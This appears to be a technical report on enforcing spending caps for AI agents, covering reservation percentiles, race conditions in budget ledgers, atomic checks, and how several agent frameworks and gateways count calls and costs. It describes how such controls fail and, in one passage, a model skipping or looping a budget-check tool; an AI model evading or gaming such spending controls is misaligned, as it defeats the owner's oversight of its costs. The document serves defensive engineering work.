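A monitor can reserve less by using a cost that most calls don't exceed, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the maximum, but the agent may then exceed its cap. Suppose 95% of the agent's calls cost $0.10 and 5% cost $0.30, independently of one another, so the 95th percentile is $0.10. If the monitor reserves that amount before each call and records every charge in full, an agent that keeps making calls until the monitor blocks one will exceed a $1.00 cap in about 9% of runs.

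With one call at a time, the cap breaks only when an expensive call starts with $0.80 or $0.90 already spent. If the agent keeps going until the monitor refuses a call, each of these totals occurs in about 91% of runs. The chance of exceeding the cap is therefore

2 × 0.91 × 0.05 ≈ 9.1%

About half of these runs end at $1.10 and the other half at $1.20. So if the reservation covers 95% of calls, about one run in eleven exceeds the cap.

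If the agent issues ten calls at once, one expensive call is enough to exceed the cap, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The average overshoot across all runs is $0.10, but in 8.6% of runs at least two calls are expensive and the overshoot is $0.40 or more.

| Share of calls that cost $0.30 | Runs over the cap, one call at a time | Runs over the cap, ten calls at once |
|---|---|---|
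| 5% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

In return, the agent gets more work done. When 5% of calls are expensive and the agent makes calls one at a time, it completes an average of 9.2 calls per run, compared with 7.4 if the monitor reserved $0.30. This gain of about 1.8 calls stays the same as the cap grows. Under a $100 cap, it would be only about 0.2% of the agent's calls, so reserving the maximum would be better for an agent that makes calls one at a time.

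Real costs may be less predictable than in this example. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that one model with fixed settings gives answers of varying lengths to the same prompt. The lengths were consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but can be very large. The most expensive 5% of calls could therefore cost far more than the 95th percentile. Costs within a run are also not independent, because the text an agent sends to the model tends to grow with every step. A percentile calculated from early calls can be too low for later ones, especially in a runaway loop.

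*Which* percentile is reasonable depends on how bad an overshoot is. Suppose a dollar of overshoot is ρ times as costly to the owner as a dollar reserved unnecessarily. At percentile q, reserving one more cent is wasteful with probability q and prevents a cent of overshoot with probability 1 − q. The two effects balance when q = ρ(1 − q), which gives

q = ρ / (ρ + 1)

*Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same formula for reserving computer memory for answers of unknown length. The monitor should reserve the 95th percentile if overshoot is 19 times as bad as unused budget, and the 99th if it is 99 times as bad. Under a hard cap, no overshoot is acceptable, so q goes to 1 and the monitor should reserve the maximum. The paper also recommends reserving more than past data suggest, because the true distribution may be worse.

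For model calls, the developer can set the output limit at a percentile of answer length without risking going over the spending cap. If 95% of answers need at most 2,000 tokens, a limit of 2,000 ensures that no output costs more than $0.04 at $20 per million tokens. The monitor can then reserve that amount instead of the $0.14 for 7,000 tokens. The 5% of answers that need more tokens will be cut off, and the agent may have to pay for a second attempt.

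## Parallel calls and the race between checking and debiting

Even with a correct call maximum, an agent can exceed its cap if its software checks several calls against the same balance before reserving any call's share. This happens easily because a language model can propose several calls in one turn. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude may do so by default, though developers can limit it to one call per turn. LangChain documents a similar setting for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each proposed call has its own identifier, so the agent's software can run the calls at the same time and still match each result to its call.

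The agent compiling a market summary might propose five searches in one turn. Running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest search, so developers have a good reason to allow it. Even if the model is limited to one call per turn, several sub-agents can still spend from the same budget at once.

### Five calls that see the same balance

Suppose the agent has a $1.00 cap, $0.50 settled and no open calls. Its software starts five tasks, one per search. Each task reads the balance (settled plus reserved money), tests whether another $0.30 fits, records a reservation and sends the search. If nothing makes one task finish these steps before the next one starts, the following can happen:

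| Step | What the five tasks do | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All read the balance | $0.50 |
| 2 | All find that $0.50 + $0.30 fits under the cap | $0.50 |
| 3 | All add a reservation of $0.30 | $2.00 |
| 4 | All send their searches | $2.00 |

The problem appears in the ledger only after all five tasks have made their decisions. If every search costs its maximum, the agent spends $2.00, twice its cap. At the usual price, the total is exactly $1.00, so a developer who tests with ordinary searches will not notice the fault.

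The possible overshoot grows with the number of tasks. Let k be the most tasks that can be between reading the balance and recording a reservation at the same time. The last task whose check succeeds must have read a balance of at most B − m. After that reading, at most k reservations can still follow, including its own, so

final total ≤ B + (k − 1) · m

With five tasks, the bound is $2.20, which the agent can reach if $0.70 is already settled when it starts. A monitor that checks only after each call has a bound of B + k · m, so reserving without an atomic check may be almost as bad as not reserving.

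Even this bound holds only if the ledger keeps every reservation. If each task calculates the new balance itself and writes it back, all five write $0.80, and four reservations are lost. The monitor then underestimates what the agent may owe and can let more calls through later.

A call limit fails in the same way. Suppose the limit is ten calls and the agent has made nine. Five parallel tasks each read a count of 9 and send one more call, which brings the total to 14. Each call is known in advance to count as one, so uncertain prices don't cause this race. The automaton for call limits avoids it by handling one event at a time, which a program with parallel tasks does not do automatically.

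### Making the check and the reservation one step

When the check and the reservation are atomic, whichever task reaches the ledger first raises the balance from $0.50 to $0.80. Each of the other four calls would then raise it to $1.10, so the monitor refuses them. The atomic step covers only the work on the ledger, so admitted calls can still run in parallel.

Settlement needs the same protection because the ledger's `settle` operation removes a reservation before it adds the actual cost. Suppose the agent has $0.60 settled and one open call that ends up costing $0.30. If another task checks the balance between those two steps, it finds only $0.60 and reserves $0.30 for a new call. The first call then brings settled spending to $0.90, and the new call may bring it to $1.20. The safest approach is to make every ledger operation atomic.

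Programmers have several standard ways to do this:

| Method | What happens to the other four tasks | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | They wait for the first task to finish, then read $0.80 | Some code changes the balance without taking the lock |
| Compare-and-set | Their writes fail because the balance is no longer $0.50, so they read it again | The comparison leaves out part of the ledger |
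| Database transaction | They wait or start again, depending on the settings | The settings let several transactions act on the same old balance |
| Single-threaded ledger | Their requests wait in a queue | The ledger starts another request before finishing the current one |

A lock is the simplest choice within one program. A task should hold it only while working on the ledger, because holding it during the search would make the calls run one at a time.

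Compare-and-set is an instruction such as "change the balance to $0.80 if it is still $0.50". Tasks don't have to wait for a lock, but they may have to retry repeatedly when many compete.

A database keeps the balance through a restart and can serve several programs, but putting the check and the reservation in one transaction does not always prevent the race. Under the default settings of PostgreSQL, a common database, two transactions can both read $0.50 before either writes. The developer can lock the record when reading it or choose the strictest isolation setting, which makes the database cancel one of two conflicting transactions. The developer can also put the test into the update itself: "add $0.30 to the reserved sum if the balance plus $0.30 is at most $1.00". If the update changes nothing, the monitor refuses the call.

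In a single-threaded ledger, only one worker can change the balance, and it handles requests one at a time from a queue. The developer can also decide which queued requests go first. For one agent, any of these methods should be fast enough, because a ledger operation takes far less time than a model call.

*DHSched* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an unprotected check fails. The system assigns live video sessions with animated avatars to servers, so the experiment concerns server capacity, not agents or money. Each session takes one place on a server, so the capacity limit is similar to a call limit. The researchers ran 20,000 simulated trials at each level of competition and tested a simple version on Redis, a widely used data store.

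| Simultaneous requests | Simulated trials over capacity | Redis trials over capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 54% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |

With atomic reservation, no trial exceeded capacity at any level. Without it, 64 requests to the Redis store exceeded capacity by up to 63 places, which equals the bound of (k − 1) · m for k = 64 and m = 1. The percentages depend on the time between reading and writing, so they don't predict how often agents will overspend. An agent that records a cost only after the call returns may leave a gap of several seconds, which gives other calls more time to pass the check.

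Sessions in this system often move between servers, and Wang and colleagues show why a comparison may need a version number. If a session moves from server A to server B and back to A, a program left on A from the first assignment still matches the current server's name. In simulated runs of this sequence, checking only the name let an outdated program act in 25.5% of cases. Adding a number that rises with each assignment prevented this in every case. A budget ledger needs similar protection if it reuses names for reservations, because a delayed settlement could otherwise remove a newer reservation with the same name.

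A monitor can still use an old balance to reject some operations early. *Agent libOS* separates a preliminary check, which rejects operations that cannot fit the budget but sets nothing aside, from the reservation it makes before sending an operation. All five searches would pass such a check at $0.50, so only the atomic reservation can determine which of them may run.

### A race in a program with one thread

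Many agents run as asynchronous programs, in which one thread switches between tasks. A task keeps the thread until it has to wait, for example for a reply from a provider. Python and JavaScript mark these points with the word `await`. Because only one task runs at a time, a developer may assume that the tasks cannot race, but this code does:

```
if spent + 0.30 <= cap:
    cost = await search(query)     # other tasks run here
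    spent = spent + cost
```

While the first search is under way, the other four tasks run the same check, and `spent` is still $0.50. The remedy is to reserve before waiting:

```
if settled + reserved + 0.30 <= cap:
    reserved = reserved + 0.30     # no wait since the check
    cost = await search(query)
    reserved = reserved - 0.30
    settled = settled + cost
```

In a program with one thread, no other task can run between the check and the reservation because neither has to wait, so together they are atomic even without a lock. The race returns if a developer adds a wait between them, such as a request to the provider to count the input tokens. The program has to finish counting before it checks the balance.

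A single line of code can also cause a lost update. In Python and JavaScript, `spent += await search(query)` reads `spent` before the wait and writes the new value afterwards. Five parallel $0.10 searches can each add their cost to the same starting value of $0.50, so the ledger ends at $0.60 instead of $1.00.

### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan reproduced this race with a parent agent that hands work to three children at once. Each child makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. He ran 30 trials under each of five conditions:

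- A: a shared Python counter that each child checks before its call and updates afterwards, without a lock.
- B: a shared Python counter with a lock and a reservation before each call.
- C: a Rust program that splits the budget into three equal parts, one for each child.
- D: the same Rust program with a larger budget.
- E: a Rust program with a shared budget, a lock and reservations, like condition B.

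The table gives amounts in units of $0.00001. The monitor reserved 31 units for each call, and each call cost 23 units, except in condition E.

| Condition | Budget | Trials over budget | Mean spending | Children admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| B: Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
| C: Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
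| D: Rust, larger split budget | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| E: Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

In condition A, all three children found the budget unspent and made their calls, which cost 69 units in total. In condition B, the first child reserved 31 units. The monitor refused the other two because a second reservation would have brought the total to 62. If they had waited for the first call to settle at 23 units, one of them could have run, because 23 + 31 is 54.

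The comparison between A and B is the most informative part of the experiment. Condition C stayed within budget only because each child received 20 units, too few for a single reservation, so no child did any work. Condition E could not have gone over budget, because its much shorter prompt cost 1 unit per call and even three unprotected calls would have cost only 3 units. However, it admitted only one of the three children, which shows that the lock and reservation worked.

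The 30 repetitions add little evidence because the trials were nearly identical, as in Khan's comparison of budget controls. He presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism and acknowledges that he wrote the faulty program for the test instead of taking it from a real product. In a related test with budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units, the unprotected counter overspent only when the budget was below the 69 units that three calls used. A program with this race may therefore work for months until somebody lowers the budget or adds another child.

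### How Rust rejects the faulty program

Khan's library uses the ownership rules of the programming language Rust, in which a value normally has one owner. Passing the value to another part of the program moves it, and the compiler, which checks the program before it runs, rejects any later use of the value from the old place. Rust copies simple values such as numbers instead, but Khan defines a budget as a type that programs cannot copy.

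Splitting a budget uses up the original and produces two smaller ones. In simplified form, with amounts in cents:

```
let (parent, child) = budget.split(30);   // 70 and 30
start_agent(child);
budget.spend(30);                         // does not compile
```

The last line fails because `budget` no longer exists after the split. If the child spends $0.10 of its $0.30, it can return the other $0.20, and the parent can merge that with its own $0.70. Two agents can never check the same money, so they don't need a lock.

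Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways. One gave the same budget to two children, another tried to copy it, and the third used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. Khan calls the budget type "affine", which means that a program may use each value at most once. It may also discard a budget unspent, which strands the money but can't cause spending to exceed the cap.

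These rules prevent certain programming errors but do not enforce the spending cap on their own. The library must still check each reservation against the remaining budget at runtime, and a call that bypasses the library has no budget check.

The guarantee also depends on limiting which code can create budgets, because any code that can create one can increase the amount it can spend. Khan restricts the function that creates budgets to an approved list of files that the developer has to review. Rust also lets programmers bypass some of its protections in code marked "unsafe". Khan forbids such code in his own library, but a typical Rust agent includes more than 100 outside packages, any of which could contain it. He also has not proved that the compiled program preserves the properties of the source code.

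Rust's ownership rules do not prevent every race. A developer can store the balance as an ordinary number behind a lock, take the lock to check the balance, release it during the call, and take it again to record the cost. This program compiles but has the same fault as condition A.

Few developers can use Khan's approach without changing languages, because none of the 21 frameworks in his catalogue is written in Rust. His Python version detects budget reuse only at runtime. For an existing Python agent, a correctly written lock and reservation give the same protection against this race, as condition B shows.

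### When a batch does not fit

With $0.50 settled, the monitor can admit only one of the five searches immediately. The developer has to decide which one, and whether running part of the batch makes sense.

The simplest policy is to admit calls in the order the model listed them. This is predictable, but the first search may not be the most useful. If five tasks compete for a lock instead, which search runs is left to chance, and the same batch can produce different results each time.

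The monitor also needs a rule for handling the remaining calls after it refuses one. Suppose the model proposes three calls with maxima of $0.30, $0.30 and $0.20. After admitting the first and refusing the second, the monitor can still admit the third, which brings the balance to exactly $1.00. This uses more of the budget, but it causes problems if the third call depends on the second. For batches of actions on a computer screen or in a browser, Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* tells developers to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure.

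If the calls are only useful together, the monitor can admit all or none of them. The five searches need up to $1.50 and only $0.50 is left, so the monitor refuses the whole batch. It has to reserve the full sum in one atomic step, because otherwise two batches can block each other. Suppose $1.00 is available and two batches of three searches need $0.90 each. If each batch reserves money one search at a time, the first may reserve enough for two searches and the second enough for one. Neither can then reserve the rest, so both give up, although either would have fitted alone. Admitting all or none also puts large batches at a disadvantage, because smaller calls can keep using the budget before enough becomes free for a large batch.

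The monitor can also return the batch to the model with a message that $0.50 is left and each search may cost $0.30. The model may then choose the most important search, combine several questions into one or use a cheaper tool. A monitor that only adds up costs cannot make these choices. But the extra model call costs money and has to fit under the cap. The message does not reserve the remaining balance, so another sub-agent may spend it before the model replies, and the monitor has to check the new proposal as usual.

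All these policies keep the agent under its cap if the reservations are atomic, but the agent may get more work done under some than others. If the monitor makes the other four searches wait instead of refusing them, the agent can complete three of the five, provided each costs the usual price. Those three start at balances of $0.50, $0.60 and $0.70, and a fourth no longer fits at $0.80.

Whichever policy the developer chooses, the agent's software should report the outcome of each call to the model. Anthropic requires a result for every call, including an error result with a short explanation for any call the software did not run. Without these results, the model would have no information about which parts of its plan were not carried out.

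Approving calls in the order they arrive can also divide a budget unevenly between agents. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents spent $0.0400 of a shared $0.05 budget, completing 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Some of this difference may reflect how many calls each sub-agent proposed, but an atomic check does not equalise their shares.

### Other gaps between checking and acting

Security researchers call this type of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition and acts on the result later, by which time the condition may have changed. For example, an agent may find a free hour in a calendar and book it after someone else has taken it.

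Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied such flaws between successive tool calls. They took 66 tasks from an existing agent benchmark, covering banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged by hand that 56 of them could contain the flaw. They then tested three defences on an agent using GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
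- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the flaws in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two risky calls into one tool reduced the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap between calls shrank by 95%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may include only flaws that the automatic monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. If so, many flaws probably remained despite the defences.

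Shortening the gap between a check and the action that relies on it makes an outside change less likely to occur in between. This helps less with a budget, because the agent's own calls may start at almost the same moment, and several can pass the check before any is debited, even when the gap is very short.

The same problem can occur within a single action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines browser agents that choose a target on a web page and act on it after the page has changed, so a click meant for one button may have a different effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) points to a similar flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

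Budgets are easier to protect than web pages or shared calendars because every change to the ledger can go through the monitor. An agent usually cannot lock a page that somebody else controls, so even if it checks the page again just before clicking, the page may change in between.

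## What agent frameworks, gateways and providers check, and when

A monitor can limit only the calls that pass through it. Even a ledger with correct maxima and atomic reservations can't enforce a cap if some of the agent's spending bypasses it, and many existing products monitor only one of the routes through which an agent can spend.

Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server that forwards requests to the model providers and can refuse them. Suppose the agent compiling a market summary makes model calls through a gateway at $0.10 each, and each reply requests three searches, also at $0.10 each. The agent's software sends the searches straight to the search service and includes the results in the next model call. The gateway's spending cap therefore covers the model calls but not the searches. A $1.00 cap allows ten model calls, which lead to thirty searches, so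 the agent spends $4.00.

A monitor inside the agent's software can see both kinds of call, but it may check at only one point in the loop. If it checks only before each model call, nothing examines the searches that follow. Let n be the most tool calls that one reply can propose, and suppose the monitor has recorded all earlier costs. One more model call and its n tool calls can start while the total is still below B, so

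final total < B + (n + 1) · m

With five searches per reply and a maximum of $0.30 for every call, the agent can end just under $2.80.

### How call limits treat a parallel batch

LangChain lets developers add middleware, code that runs at fixed points in the agent's loop. Its tool-call limit middleware can cover one tool or all of them, and it counts calls per run or per thread, a conversation that can span several runs. It checks the limit after the model replies and before the tools run. In the source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *after_model()*, the middleware sorts the proposed calls into allowed and blocked. It updates the count after each call it allows, then checks the next call in the batch against the new count. One of LangChain's tests sets a limit of one and proposes three searches at once. The first runs, and the other two return error messages to the model.

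Developers choose what happens when a batch exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is ten, the agent has made eight calls, and the model proposes five searches. LangChain offers three settings:

- "continue", the default, runs two searches and returns errors for the other three. The model decides what to do next.
- "error" raises an exception before any of the five runs.
- "end" stops the agent and skips all five, including the two that would have fitted.

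Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, checks the whole batch before running any of it. According to its source code, the framework calculates what the call count would be after the pending calls. Here the count would be 13, which is over the limit, so the framework raises an exception and none of the searches runs.

Pydantic AI and LangChain do not limit tool calls unless the developer sets a number. Pydantic AI limits model requests to 50 per run by default, and LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* offers an optional limit on model calls. A reply that proposes five searches counts as one model call, so these limits do not cap the number of searches.

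Where the developer places the check matters as much as how it counts. In *Implement ToolLimitationNode in stateGraph*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Dev had built an agent by hand in LangGraph, LangChain's library for arranging an agent as a graph of steps. Dev set a limit of five calls and asked the agent for six images, and all six calls ran. The limiter came after the step that runs the tools, a position described in a code comment as the only correct one.

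Another forum member moved the limiter between the model and the tools. Because this version used the "end" setting, no tool ran when Dev tried it with six proposed calls and a limit of three. Dev wanted three results and three error messages. The other member replied that the built-in middleware does not cover this case and later posted revised code that blocks the excess calls and runs the rest. In LangChain's test, its ready-made agent also does this in "continue" mode, so the gap seems to affect graphs that developers assemble themselves.

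### Calls that the counter misses

A call limit is exact only if the counter includes every call. The `max_tool_calls` setting in OpenAI's Responses API limits how many built-in tool calls a model may make while it produces one response. In the forum thread *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, a user reports that 18 web searches completed under a limit of 10. The stored record lists 8 searches, then a compaction of the conversation, then 10 more searches and an 11th that never finished. The user suspects that compaction resets the counter. The record fits this explanation, since the agent completed 10 searches after the compaction before the limiter stopped it, and another response in the same conversation also stopped after 10.

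This is one observation that the user had not yet tried to reproduce. If the explanation is right, a response with c compactions can run up to 10 · (c + 1) searches. At $0.10 each, the 18 searches would have cost $1.80 instead of the expected $1.00. The developer's own monitor could not have stopped the searches, because they ran on OpenAI's servers within a single call.

Pydantic AI counts only successful tool calls toward its tool-call limit. In the copy of its source code hosted by Glama, it adds one to the count after the tool returns a result. A failed search may cost as much as a successful one, but it doesn't add to the count. A separate limit allows each tool one retry by default, so the run ends if the same tool fails in two successive steps. An agent whose calls alternately fail and succeed stays within the retry limit, so it can make 20 calls under a tool-call limit of ten.

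The request count can also be too low. Pydantic defines it as the number of model responses that the run keeps. If one model fails and the framework falls back to another, it may send more requests than it counts. Whether the extra requests cost anything depends on the provider.

LangChain's per-run count, by contrast, is too high because it includes blocked calls, which the per-thread count leaves out. This is why Dev received the message "run limit exceeded (6/3 calls)" although none of the six calls had run.

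### Spending limits that act one response late

Token and dollar limits in these products mostly rely on reported usage. Pydantic AI checks its token limits after each response and again before the next request, but the second check refuses the request only if past usage already exceeds the limit. An agent that has used exactly 100,000 tokens under a limit of 100,000 can therefore make another request. An optional setting counts the input tokens before each request, which requires an extra call to the provider, but the length of the reply remains unknown.

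Newer versions of Pydantic AI also have a cost limit. If a response takes the run over this limit, the run stops before starting any searches requested in that response. This removes the n tool calls from the bound above and leaves an overshoot of at most one model call. The framework only prices model usage, so fees that a search service charges separately do not count towards the limit.

Pydantic offers SpendLimits for budgets that cover several runs. It adds each response's price to a total for the day or another period and refuses the next request once the total reaches the budget. Several runs can pass this check while their requests are still open, so the earlier bound for late checks, B + k · m, applies, where k is the number of open requests across all runs.

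Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service hosts whole agent sessions, so it can count more than a gateway can. A session's budget covers model tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and running time at $0.08 an hour. The platform checks the budget before each model request but not during it, so a session can exceed its budget. At these rates, a few extra searches add little, and the overshoot comes mainly from a long model reply. The budget uses list prices, so a session that stops at $1.00 would cost a customer with a 20% discount on everything only $0.80. The platform does not count charges from a commercial database that the agent queries with its own account.

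Cloudflare sells a gateway that calculates the cost of each model request from its token usage and adds it to a running total. Before forwarding a request, the gateway checks whether spending is already over any limit that applies, such as a daily or monthly one. Requests still in progress can therefore take the total past a limit. The limits cover only models whose prices Cloudflare knows.

In Khan's comparison, the LiteLLM gateway also checked its budget after each call. That may have changed, because a 2026 Microsoft post about the company's own budget system lists a LiteLLM documentation page that covers budgets for agent sessions and reserving spending. A gateway can also inspect tool calls before they run, since the model's reply, which contains the proposed calls, passes through it. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* does this to allow or deny tools by name. In the sample configuration,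 the check has the mode "post_call", which means it runs after the model call but before the tool runs. Rules based on names do not add up costs, but a similar check could count the proposed calls.

Limits on a whole account or access key are also too large to contain a single runaway agent. If a company has an account limit of $1,000 a month and runs meant to cost $1.00 each, one runaway agent can use up whatever is left for the month. If the limit refuses requests, every other agent on the account then stops too, and if it only sends an alert, the runaway agent continues. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway at all, because the total becomes known only afterwards. This applies to monitors that poll a provider's usage reports, which Pydantic describes as billing tools that update only after the requests have happened, but it overstates the problem for gateways such as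 Cloudflare's, which update the total as requests finish.

### Where a developer can add a reservation

To reserve money before each tool call, a developer needs a point in the framework that sees the call and can stop it. Besides the call limits, LangChain's middleware has a hook that intercepts each tool execution, where the developer can reserve the call's maximum cost first and settle afterwards. *Blocking spend at execution layer*, a LangChain forum post promoting a product for this purpose, complains that LangChain's callbacks can record a tool call but not block it.

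OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has guardrails, checks that can halt a run. In the forum thread *Why Agents SDK needs a before tool call hook*, contributors recommend either wrapping each expensive tool in an ordinary budget check or attaching a guardrail to the tool's input. They agree that the check should not be a tool the model chooses to call, because the model could skip it or call it in a loop.

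The sample code in the thread instead attaches a check to the input of the whole agent, with a fixed estimate of $0.05. The function receives the agent's input rather than a proposed tool call, so it cannot distinguish a $0.02 lookup from a $0.30 search. It may also run only once before an agent makes fifty searches. The person who posted the code asks whether a guardrail can obtain an estimate for each tool, which a reservation requires.

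The next table compares the checks. All can block some later call, but they differ in what they count and how much an agent can do before they block it.

| System and version | What it counts | When it checks | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain tool-call limit, version 1 (LangChain's JavaScript package 1.4.0 also has it) | Tool calls per run or thread | After the model's reply, before the tools | Runs the calls that fit, or none, depending on the setting |
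| LangChain model-call limit, version 1 | Model calls per run or thread | Before each model call | A batch of tool calls has no effect on the count |
| Pydantic AI tool-call limit, source from before the cost limit | Successful tool calls | Before the tools | Runs all or none |
| Pydantic AI token and cost limits, newer documentation | Model usage in one run | After each response | Skips the tool calls of a response that crosses the limit |
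| Pydantic SpendLimits, undated documentation | Model cost per period | Before each request, using past costs | Several runs can pass together |
| OpenAI `max_tool_calls`, report with GPT-5.6 (2026) | Built-in tool calls in one response | During the response, on OpenAI's servers | 18 ran under a limit of 10 in one report |
| OpenAI Agents SDK tool guardrail, undated thread | Whatever the developer's code counts | Before the tool | Depends on the developer's ledger |
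| Claude Managed Agents, undated documentation | Tokens, web searches, running time | Before each model request | No check within a request |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway, undated documentation | Model cost per period | Before each request, using past costs | Open requests are not yet in the total |
| LiteLLM budget, as Khan tested it (2026) | Model cost | After each call | Open requests are not yet in the total |

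### TokenOps and the budget of a whole run

A gateway groups requests by access key, but a single agent run can spend money through several keys, providers and programs. Microsoft built TokenOps to track spending by run instead. Every call carries its run's identifier. A wrapper around the model client and the tools reads the run's spending before each call, then allows, changes or refuses the call. No language model is involved in this decision.

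Ten policies cover different causes of high spending, including loops, oversized tool results and too many simultaneous calls. Three of them deal with the budget directly. In the running example, they would act as follows:

1. At about 80% of the budget, or $0.80, the wrapper steers the agent. It switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and adds an instruction to answer with what the agent already has. It does this once per run.
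2. If the worst case of the next call does not fit, the wrapper shortens the permitted reply or halts the run.
3. At $1.00, it halts the run, and only an operator can resume it.

The second policy can use money that a plain reservation rule would leave unspent. With $0.20 left, the reservation rule refuses the earlier model call, which can cost $0.16 for input and $0.14 for output. A wrapper can instead allow the call with an output limit of 2,000 tokens, which lowers its maximum cost to $0.20, though the agent may get an incomplete answer.

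The guarantee depends on where TokenOps keeps the total. Within one program, the total is in memory and takes almost no time to read. If the run spans several programs, a strict check has to read a shared store over the network before each call. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the shared store just after the call. Two programs can then both read a total of $0.70 and each send a call for $0.30, which brings the total to $1.30. The strict setting may leave a smaller gap, because the sample code reads the spending and records the new call in separate steps. To enforce the cap reliably, the store would have to do both in a single step and count each open call at its maximum cost.

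Microsoft found a cruder version of this fault in its own tests. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran in separate programs with the same run identifier and a joint budget of $2. Each program kept its own counter, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. A shared ledger fixed the problem. The test was easier than one with two agents working at the same time, because the summarizer started only after the research agent had finished and a slightly late total was good enough.

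In 27 trials, the policies reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no controls at all, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the budget check from that of cheaper models and shorter prompts. In its post, Microsoft gives no figures for answer quality, although several of the policies push the agent to finish early. It also does not explain whether the one run that still did not finish under the cap overspent or the wrapper halted it.

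### A policy language needs a ledger

AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, recommends setting budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, and checking them before a call instead of sending alerts afterwards. It recommends writing the budgets as rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and applying them at Amazon's AgentCore Gateway. Because the gateway is outside the agent, a manipulated prompt cannot switch the rules off. AWS also suggests slowing an agent down as its daily budget runs out, so that heavy but legitimate use does not end in a sudden stop.

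Cedar was designed for questions such as whether a given user may open a given file. It decides each request from the rules and the facts supplied with that request, and it remembers nothing from one request to the next. A budget rule for the running example could look like this in simplified form, with amounts in cents:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.committed + context.maximum > 100 };
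```

`maximum` is the call maximum, and `committed` is settled spending plus open reservations. The rule can compare these numbers, but another component has to keep the total and supply it with each request. AWS advises tracking cumulative costs per session but doesn't name the component that should do it. The dashboards it recommends display usage, but a total taken from them would be out of date, like any other late report. If the gateway forwards only tool calls, the ledger must also get the costs of model calls from another source.

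Even with an accurate total, an agent can exceed the cap by proposing several calls at once. If five searches each reach the policy check while `committed` is 50, the rule allows all five, since 50 + 30 is below 100, and the agent may spend $2.00. The gateway could prevent this by locking the ledger before Cedar evaluates the rule and unlocking it only after recording the reservation.

The gateway could also reserve the money first and check the cap afterwards. The ledger adds $0.30 for each search in turn, for totals of $0.80, $1.10, $1.40, $1.70 and $2.00, and the rule compares each new total with the cap. Only the first search passes, and the gateway releases the other four reservations. Spending stays within the cap because the gateway sends a call only if its maximum cost fits on top of all earlier reservations. However, a reservation that is about to be refused can briefly block a cheaper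 call that would have fitted.

### A budget hook that gives the money back

rig-compose is a Rust library for coordinating the tool calls of agents. Version 0.3.0 includes a budget hook, `DispatchBudgetHook`, that looks like a monitor with reservations but does not cap total spending. According to the source code in rig_compose's *budget.rs*, the hook reserves a fixed amount before each tool call and stops if the budget is too small. When the call ends, successfully or not, it returns the whole amount.

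The hook limits the worst-case cost of the calls in progress, not the total cost of the run. With a budget of 100 cents and 30 cents reserved per call, it allows three calls at once and refuses a fourth. When one returns, its 30 cents become available again, whatever the call cost. An agent that makes one call at a time could therefore make 15,000 calls and have the full 100 cents available before each of them.

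This behaviour is right for resources that become free again, such as places in a queue, and the source lists "dispatch slots" as one use. But the introduction to the same file includes "dollars burned" among the things a budget can control, so a developer could easily mistake the hook for a spending cap.

The hook cannot settle a call at its actual cost because it does not use the call's result. A developer could supply a budget that ignores the returned amounts, but the hook would then only limit each run to three calls.

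A separate part of the library, `TokenBudget`, does keep spent tokens deducted from the budget. It reserves an estimated number of tokens for each model call in one atomic step and later replaces the estimate with the reported usage. If a call uses more than its estimate, the library deducts the excess from the remaining budget, but the supplied implementation stops at zero and discards any excess beyond that.

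Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and three calls reserve 30,000 each, which leaves 10,000. The balance then develops as follows:

| Event | Balance in the library | Correct balance |
|---|---|---|
| Three calls reserve 30,000 each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Call 1 uses 60,000 | 0 | −20,000 |
| Call 2 uses 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Call 3 uses 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The library now allows a fourth call with an estimate of 30,000 tokens, although only 20,000 are left. If that call uses its full estimate, total usage reaches 110,000 tokens. The library's tests include a call that exceeds its estimate, but only when enough budget remains to cover the excess. A second counter in the library records total usage correctly, so a developer could detect the error by comparing the two counters.

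## One budget shared by several agents or machines

Agents on different machines can overspend a shared budget even if each machine checks and reserves in one atomic step. Microsoft's two programs could overspend a shared budget of $2 because each kept its own counter.

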